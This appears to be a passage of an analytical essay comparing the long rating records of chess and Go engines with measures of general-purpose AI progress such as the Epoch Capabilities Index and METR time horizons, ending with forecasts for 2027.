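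These tests are also narrower than the old lists, because they measure how well an engine exploits or survives a bad opening. Someone who plays from the normal starting position may see no difference between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 19, because both will draw. Whether chess engines are still improving therefore depends partly on which of these tasks one cares about.

Draws distort comparisons of thinking time less. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two versions are a little over three years apart, so the time needed fell by a factor of about 1.75 a year. Hippke's 32-fold saving between versions 3 and 13 works out at a factor of about 1.54 a year. By this measure, progress had not slowed by 2024. But this measure is also biased, because a strong engine gains so little from extra time that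 a small improvement in the engine can save a lot of time.

### How high could ratings go?

Draws limit how far any opponent's rating can exceed a player's, so Regan can estimate a ceiling without knowing anything about perfect play. In his essay, he considers a human rated 2800 who draws one game in 50 against any engine and loses the rest. That is a 1% score, which corresponds to a gap of 800 points, so no engine could exceed 3600 against that player. To reach 4000, an engine would have to concede only one draw in 500 games.

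The same argument gives a lower ceiling when engines play each other. Regan supposed that the best engines of 2014, rated about 3300, could draw at least one game in five against anybody. They would then score at least 10%, so the best possible player would be rated less than 400 points above them, or under 3700. This estimate assumes the engines had no fixed weakness that a perfect opponent could exploit every time. Regan suggested they could avoid being exploited this way by choosing slightly inferior moves at random.

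Other estimates are higher or lower, depending on how people made them.

| Estimated ceiling | Basis |
|---|---|
| 3570, or under 3500 | Regan's model of how errors fall as ratings rise, extended to zero errors |
| Under 3700 | Regan's assumption about draws between engines |
| 4000–4500 | Diminishing returns from faster computers, in a discussion that Regan reports |
| About 4200 | A forum member's reading of charts of draw rates against ratings |
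| About 4000 | Kominek's tests of Stockfish with more and more search |

The 3570 estimate of the ceiling is the weakest. Regan's model used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves, so zero errors meant always agreeing with Rybka 3, not playing perfectly. Adding another engine, Houdini, to the evaluation lowered the estimate to under 3500. Graham Laight, the forum member who put the ceiling at 4200 in December 2024, raised his estimate to 4500 less than a year later.

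Kominek's estimate has the best evidence. He tested five versions of Stockfish from a set of 324 shuffled starting positions, repeatedly doubling the number of positions they could search. The largest gain from one doubling was 100 points for version 1.31 and 319 for version 16. Returns diminished at higher levels, and he saw a limit very close to 4000. He set his scale to match CCRL's main list, but he expects a lower limit on that list because CCRL uses balanced openings. He thinks 4500 may be reasonable with openings that favour one side.

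In September 2026, Banks listed Stockfish 18 at 3829 in CCRL's ratings for the same 324 positions. If the scales match, which is uncertain, Stockfish was about 170 points below the limit set by perfect play, and a perfect player would score about 73% against it. At 30 points a year, it would reach the limit in less than six years, though its gains should shrink well before then. The fourteen best engines on the list were already within 72 points of one another.

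Kominek also explains why people once expected a straight line. Early researchers tested searches of up to eight or nine plies, which fell on the steep middle part of an S-shaped curve. They fitted a line to it and argued about whether returns were diminishing, but they could not have known from those data where the curve would level off.

It is therefore hard to tell in chess whether measured gains are shrinking because engines play almost perfectly or because the tests no longer distinguish stronger engines from weaker ones. Engines get so close to the best possible results from balanced openings that little improvement is left to measure. However, they still make mistakes from unbalanced openings, and better versions make fewer, so the ceiling depends as much on the test as on the engines.

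### Forecasts of the end

People have often predicted that the gains would stop sooner than they did. In 1990 the chess programmer Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship strength "in any foreseeable time" (quoted by Regan). Deep Thought's designers predicted that a deep enough search would reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue, which grew out of Deep Thought, beat Kasparov in 1997 at a strength between the two forecasts.

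In the thread *future of top engines* (2015), one forum member predicted that the best software of 2025 would be more than 200 points stronger than Stockfish 6 on the same hardware, while others thought even 200 points impossible. Stockfish passed the 200-point mark years before 2025. A reply in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) quotes Pohl's fear, in December 2025, that after one more gain "the Stockfish progress will stall again". His own tests later showed a gain of 45 points between the end of January and late November 2026.

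The forecasters usually had good reasons to think that the current method was running out, but they wrongly assumed that nobody would find another. This is the best evidence that a long trend can continue after the techniques behind it are exhausted. The game itself could still set a ceiling, since no new technique can win a drawn position against perfect defence.

### Which games get long records

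Chess has a long record of rising ratings partly because programs improved slowly. If they had gone from beginner to near-perfect play in five years, only those five years of ratings would show much improvement, and few people would cite them as a precedent. Checkers has less left to measure because researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw.

A long record also needs people who keep measuring. The SSDF list ended in 2023, and so did the series that Our World in Data based on it. Two of CEGT's lists have stopped because nobody is available to run them, and the CCRL update of September 2026 names just six active testers. If they stopped testing, the record would end even if engines kept improving.

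In Go, the measurements stopped much sooner. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, less than two years after its first win over a professional, and later published results only for its successors. Open programs continued to improve. David Wu, the creator of one such program, KataGo, reported in 2019 that it had surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computing power. Volunteers have since trained stronger networks, but the project rates them mainly through games against one another, on its own scale, so their ratings can't simply be added to AlphaGo's curve. The two-stone match against Shin Jin-seo in 2026 is a rare outside check on those ratings.

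Go may have more room for improvement than chess. Regan notes that each player makes over a hundred moves in a game and that the difference between a win and a loss is very fine. Go's usual rules also make draws impossible. Ratings still have a ceiling, because if two perfect players swapped colours between games, the side that the rules favour would win every time and each player would score half the points.

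Chess is much weaker evidence about how long other trends will last if it was chosen because its own trend lasted so long. Suppose that trends have a fixed chance of ending each year. If the chance is 2%, about 45% of trends last at least 40 years, but if it is 10%, only 1.5% do. A randomly chosen trend that lasted 40 years would therefore favour the 2% figure by about 30 to 1. But if someone picked the longest of 50 trends, the chance that it lasted 40 years would be about even at 10% and almost certain at 2%, so a 40-year trend would favour the 2% figure by only about 2 to 1.

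People cite chess because its record is unusually long and regular. Its decades of steady gains show that such a trend is possible, but this selection makes them weak evidence about how long a typical trend lasts.

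## Whether game records are a guide to general-purpose AI

Forecasters cite chess and Go because the ratings seem to show how machine capability responds to time, money and computing power. Applying the lesson to general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, takes four premises:

1. Some scale measures general capability in the way that Elo measures playing strength.
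2. Multiplying the inputs by a fixed factor adds a roughly fixed amount of capability.
3. The inputs will keep multiplying.
4. General-purpose AI resembles board games in the respects that gave their records their shape.

If the first is false, there is no trend to extrapolate, and if the second or third is false, the trend's slope will change. The fourth matters because AI could share a pattern with two games by chance, in which case the games' later history would not be evidence about AI's.

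### Scales that imitate Elo

Most tests of AI models are useful for only a few months or years before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised a way of joining many such tests into one long scale, and Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method treats each test as an opponent. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* that takes a test of difficulty *D* should get

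expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *α*, the test's slope, sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, ignoring release dates and computing power. It then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

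This is the Elo formula with a different slope. Models don't all have to take the same tests, just as engines on a rating list don't all have to play each other. The zero point is arbitrary, and Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum. Scores also change as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an early version of the index and 153.1 in September 2026.

An ECI point is harder to interpret than an Elo point because its effect on the expected score depends on the test's slope. A 100-point Elo lead implies an expected score of 0.64 whoever the players are. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The Elo formula has a slope of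 (ln 10)/400, or 0.00576, so those ten points equal about 139 Elo points on WeirdML and 365 on ARC-AGI. There is therefore no single conversion from ECI to Elo, and no way to tell whether AI is improving faster than chess engines did in points per year.

Chatbot arenas are the closest counterpart to game ratings in general-purpose AI. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the votes. According to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*, Gemini 3 reached 1,501 in November 2025 and overtook Grok 4.1, which had 1,483. An 18-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes between the two, though the book calls the margin meaningful. An arena rating predicts which answer people will prefer, and visitors can judge tone and layout much more easily than they can check a difficult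 proof. When both answers are good enough, the vote is nearly random, which narrows the rating gaps much as draws do in chess.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Each task acts as an opponent whose rating is the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The logarithm of a time horizon therefore corresponds to an Elo rating, and the time horizon itself to Bradley–Terry strength.

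This explains why two popular graphs of AI progress look so different. The ECI rises in a nearly straight line while time horizons curve sharply upwards, because the ECI is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, shows the problem with reading time horizons literally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. In minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings and a 5-point rise in the ECI.

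| | Elo | ECI | Arena rating | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Another engine | A test | Another model's answer | A timed task |
| A gap predicts | Expected score | Scores, by an amount that varies with the test | Share of votes | Ratio of task lengths |
| Zero point | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Real |
| What limits it in practice | Draws and perfect play | Supply of hard tests | Voters' ability to tell answers apart | Supply of long tasks |

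Of the four measures, only the time horizon has a unit that means something outside the contest, but long time horizons are hard to measure reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates for the rest. METR has since warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as the best models complete nearly all the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one statistical correction that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

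Time horizons do escape one limit of chess ratings. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model in which a task needs *n* steps in a row and the AI fails each with probability *ε*. It then completes half of all tasks of length

*n* = log 0.5 / log(1 − *ε*) ≈ 0.69/*ε*

An error rate of 1% per step gives a time horizon of 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.5% gives 138. Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, however low the rate already is. In chess, halving an engine's mistakes eventually adds almost nothing to its rating, whereas tasks can always be made longer if someone writes them.

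Lewis has a deeper objection, which applies to all the scales. Winning is more or less what it means to be good at chess, but tests measure an AI's capability only indirectly, and the relationship between test results and capability could stretch or squash the scale at any point. The index also reduces capability to a single number, although the ranking of models can differ by subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics, but its score of 164 in software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

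Rankings of this kind are adequate for judging whether models are improving and, roughly, whether the pace has changed. They are much less useful for deciding whether progress is linear or exponential, because the answer depends on the scale. The first premise holds for performance on the kinds of test people have managed to write so far.

### How fast the measures have risen

The best ECI score has risen as follows, based on Epoch AI's figures up to March 2026 and the September score for GPT-6 Astra.

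| Month | Leading model | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 19 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 15 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 15 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 14 |

After a flat year and a sudden jump, the index has climbed for two years about as regularly as the SSDF list ever did. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 and found a gain of 14 points a year. Extended to mid-September 2026, the line gives 165.8, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score.

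What happened in 2024 is disputed. That September, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's trend line for earlier kinds of model rises by only 6 points a year, and its line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points higher. That step equals about nine months of earlier progress, by the measure AI Impacts uses for discontinuities, compared with at least five years for AlphaGo. The change in slope matters more than the step, as it did in Go.

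Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration. The 6-point average combines the flat year after GPT-4 with a much faster year. The index rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, neither of which is a reasoning model. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, looked for a break in the trend at any date and found one in April 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* similarly finds that time horizons began growing faster in February or March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning model.

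Lewis suspects that much of the speed-up comes from changes in the tests. Many new tests came out in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's tasks also fall into two groups. The easiest quarter are very short, while the rest are longer and probably separate models more sharply. Progress seems to speed up just where models pass from one group to the other. The index and the time horizon could therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement weak evidence of a real speed-up. The same problem arises in joining the SSDF and CCRL chess rating lists.

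Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a partial check by fitting eight curves to early data on four measures and testing them on later data. The ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index all sped up, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best. WeirdML, which has no joins because it is a single test, showed no speed-up. That fits Lewis's explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's view that developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions. There is only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. A speed-up in mathematics and programming seems likely, but it is uncertain whether general capability has sped up too.

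Time horizons have grown faster than their early trend. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. On METR's revised tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 is a little over four months, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates recent growth at tenfold a year. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a language model's guesses of how long people would take, finds a doubling every 4.8 months. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. The two series differ in level but have roughly the same slope, like two rating lists with different zeros.

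Extending the old trend failed within weeks. It implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours for the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes her month-old forecasts of software engineering ability as already much too conservative.

### What computing power explains

The record is much less regular for the second premise, which concerns gains per multiplication of inputs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. If that rate had held throughout, the best models would have gained about 10 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute before reasoning models appeared, and over 20 afterwards.

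Training compute grew more slowly in the second period, which makes the change larger. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on further training of a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 150, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. This is comparable to a chess engine gaining a year's progress on an older computer, as Stockfish did when it adopted a neural network.

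Theory also suggests that bigger training runs explain only a small part of the growth in time horizons. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Training compute grows four to five times a year, so larger runs alone would double the time horizon about every three years, while the observed doubling time is four to seven months. The calculation assumes independent steps and a simple link between a model's prediction errors and its failures, but it would have to be badly wrong to account for the difference.

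A single AI model, like a chess engine, gains less and less from extra time to think. Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which extra computing power during a task produces shrinking gains in the time horizon. Stockfish 8 and the network that Braun trained show a similar pattern. The overall trend continues because developers replace each model as its gains level off.

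The second premise is therefore false if "inputs" means training compute. It may be true of a broader mix of data, researchers, experiments and all computing power, but nobody has measured that mix well enough to say. Nobody has done so for chess either, where the 242 points per tenfold increase include gains from decades of better programming.

### Whether the inputs can keep multiplying

| | Yearly growth in computing power | Time for a tenfold increase |
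|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 38% | 7 years |
| Go programs | 95% | 3.4 years |
| Training of leading AI models, since 2010 | 300–400% | 1.4–1.7 years |

The first two rows show computing power used during play and the third shows computing power used in training, so only the growth rates are comparable. If training computing power grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, AI developers would take about 13 years to match the growth in computing power that chess programs had between 1957 and 2019.

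Progress in computer chess didn't depend on a growing budget, because programmers mostly waited for better computers. AI developers also have to buy more of them. If the computing power a dollar buys improves by 38% a year, training compute can grow 4.5-fold a year only if spending more than triples annually. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in five years by one that costs about $370 billion. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the growth can continue only while revenue rises fast enough to pay for it. So far it has, but no industry can triple its spending every year indefinitely.

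The effect of a slowdown in training compute growth depends on software progress. The table shows what happens if compute growth falls to the chess rate of 38% and software progress continues as before. It assumes that capability is log-linear in effective computing power, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software, and that the index rises 14 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold.

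| Software progress per year | Growth of effective computing power before | After | ECI points per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3 |
| Threefold | 13.5-fold | 4.1-fold | 8 |
| Tenfold | 45-fold | 14-fold | 10 |

The first row also covers the case in which software improves only as training runs grow. Tenfold is Ho's best guess, and threefold is the more cautious assumption. The slowdown would cut progress by about 30% to 80%. Progress would probably be slower than the bottom row shows, because researchers test new software on the same kinds of chip, and some software gains appear only at large scale. Cheap automated researchers could make it faster.

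Growth in one input can also hit a limit before growth in the total does. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A developer that spends 1% of its budget on this training can easily increase that spending tenfold, and perhaps tenfold again, but after that the spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The index showed no sign of this slowdown up to September 2026.

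### What board games have that most work lacks

Game programs and general-purpose AI have more in common than a formula. In both, any single system gains less and less from extra computing power, and new methods have kept arriving as old ones stopped producing gains. People have repeatedly predicted an end to progress too early. Developers of general-purpose AI also adopted methods from game programs, including learning by trial and error from automatic scores.

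Those methods depend on features of games that most human work lacks. The rules of Go are short and never change, a computer can score a finished game instantly, and AlphaGo Zero could generate 29 million games without human input. A developer who wants to train a model to manage a building project or write a good history book has to construct the practice task and a way to mark it, both of which chess programmers got free. Constructing these is expensive, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments of this kind.

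On tasks whose answers are easy to check, general-purpose models have improved much as game programs did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The evidence is weaker for other tasks. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. Epoch AI likewise cautions that the speed-up it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual because people and organisations adapt slowly.

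Game records are thus a better guide to mathematics and programming than to other parts of general capability, and the indices mostly measure these two subjects. A straight line on the ECI is much weaker evidence about work that nobody knows how to mark. AI may still become able to do such work, since skills learned on checkable tasks can carry over to others. How well they carry over is the main open question about the fourth premise, and studying chess and Go programs can't settle it, because each does only one thing.

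General-purpose AI could also progress faster than game programs did, because its developers have far larger budgets than the volunteers who test Stockfish. If Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo is right, those budgets also make a sudden jump less likely.

The more important difference is that AI models help to build their successors. Chess engines have done this only narrowly, as when Stockfish's developers trained its network on positions that Leela had evaluated. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to heeki's *Moving faster than policy*. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

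Writing code is only part of research, and a model can save researchers a lot of time without producing good research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the gain in research productivity is still below the level at which progress would become self-reinforcing.

Chess offers almost no precedent for feedback in which AI helps improve itself. The Stockfish data show how returns fall when people run more tests, but the engine never proposed changes to its own code. If AI begins to supply ideas as well, ideas could become the fastest-growing input, though they were the slowest-growing in chess.

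### Chess without a chess engine

General-purpose models also play chess, and their results suggest that strength at one game is a poor measure of broader ability. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1750, close to the best home computers of 1985, although it attempted an illegal move in 16% of its games. Two years later *LLM Chess* rated the reasoning model o3 below 800 when it ran with little thinking time, even though o3 is far more capable overall, scoring almost 30 points above the GPT-3.5 models on the ECI.

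The two ratings come from different scales and set-ups. Acher had the model continue the written record of a game, a kind of text it had probably seen many times in training, while *LLM Chess* made models choose moves in a conversation. But a gap of nearly 1,000 points in the wrong direction is hard to explain by the scales alone. Both results are also several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 play.

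Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, a newer test that measures learning rather than existing skill by having models play a complex board game repeatedly. The models struggled to improve. AlphaGo Zero did learn from its own games, but it needed millions of them. A model with access to a computer can play good chess more easily by running Stockfish.

### Three readings of the record

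If AI follows the pattern of chess, the current trend would continue. Epoch AI's fit gives an ECI of about 170 at the start of 2027, so another year at the same rate would take it to about 184. At 5 points per doubling, time horizons would grow about sevenfold in that year. AI would still reach human level abruptly in any one task, as Jones argued about horses, and faster than it did in chess. Chess engines took about 15 years to go from an expected score of 10% against a given player to one of 90%. Going from 10% to 90% on a test like ARC-AGI takes 21 ECI points, or a year and a half at the present rate, and on one like WeirdML it takes 55 points, or about four years.

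The Go record supports a different forecast, in which a new method raises both the index and its rate of growth. If the changes of 2024 were repeated proportionally at the start of 2027, the index would jump by about 10 points, then rise by about 31 over the next year, reaching roughly 212 by the start of 2028. A jump equal to 5.4 years of progress, the low estimate for AlphaGo, would add about 76 points at once. AI speeding up its own development would also fit this forecast, although it would not depend on a single discovery.

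The recent flattening of chess ratings suggests diminishing returns. In AI, the most likely cause of a similar slowdown is slower growth in inputs, since general tasks have no equivalent of a drawn starting position. If training compute grew at the chess rate, the index would gain between 3 and 10 points in 2027 and end the year between 173 and 180. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slowdown but still gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence.

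| Reading | ECI at the start of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Steady | About 184 |
| Abrupt, repeating 2024 | About 212 |
| Abrupt, with a jump the size of AlphaGo's | Over 245 |
| Diminishing returns | 173–180 |

A single model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so after one year it would be hard to tell the steady forecast from the mildest slowdown. An abrupt change would be obvious if there were tests hard enough to measure it. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with a score of 170 already gets over 99% on a test like ARC-AGI.
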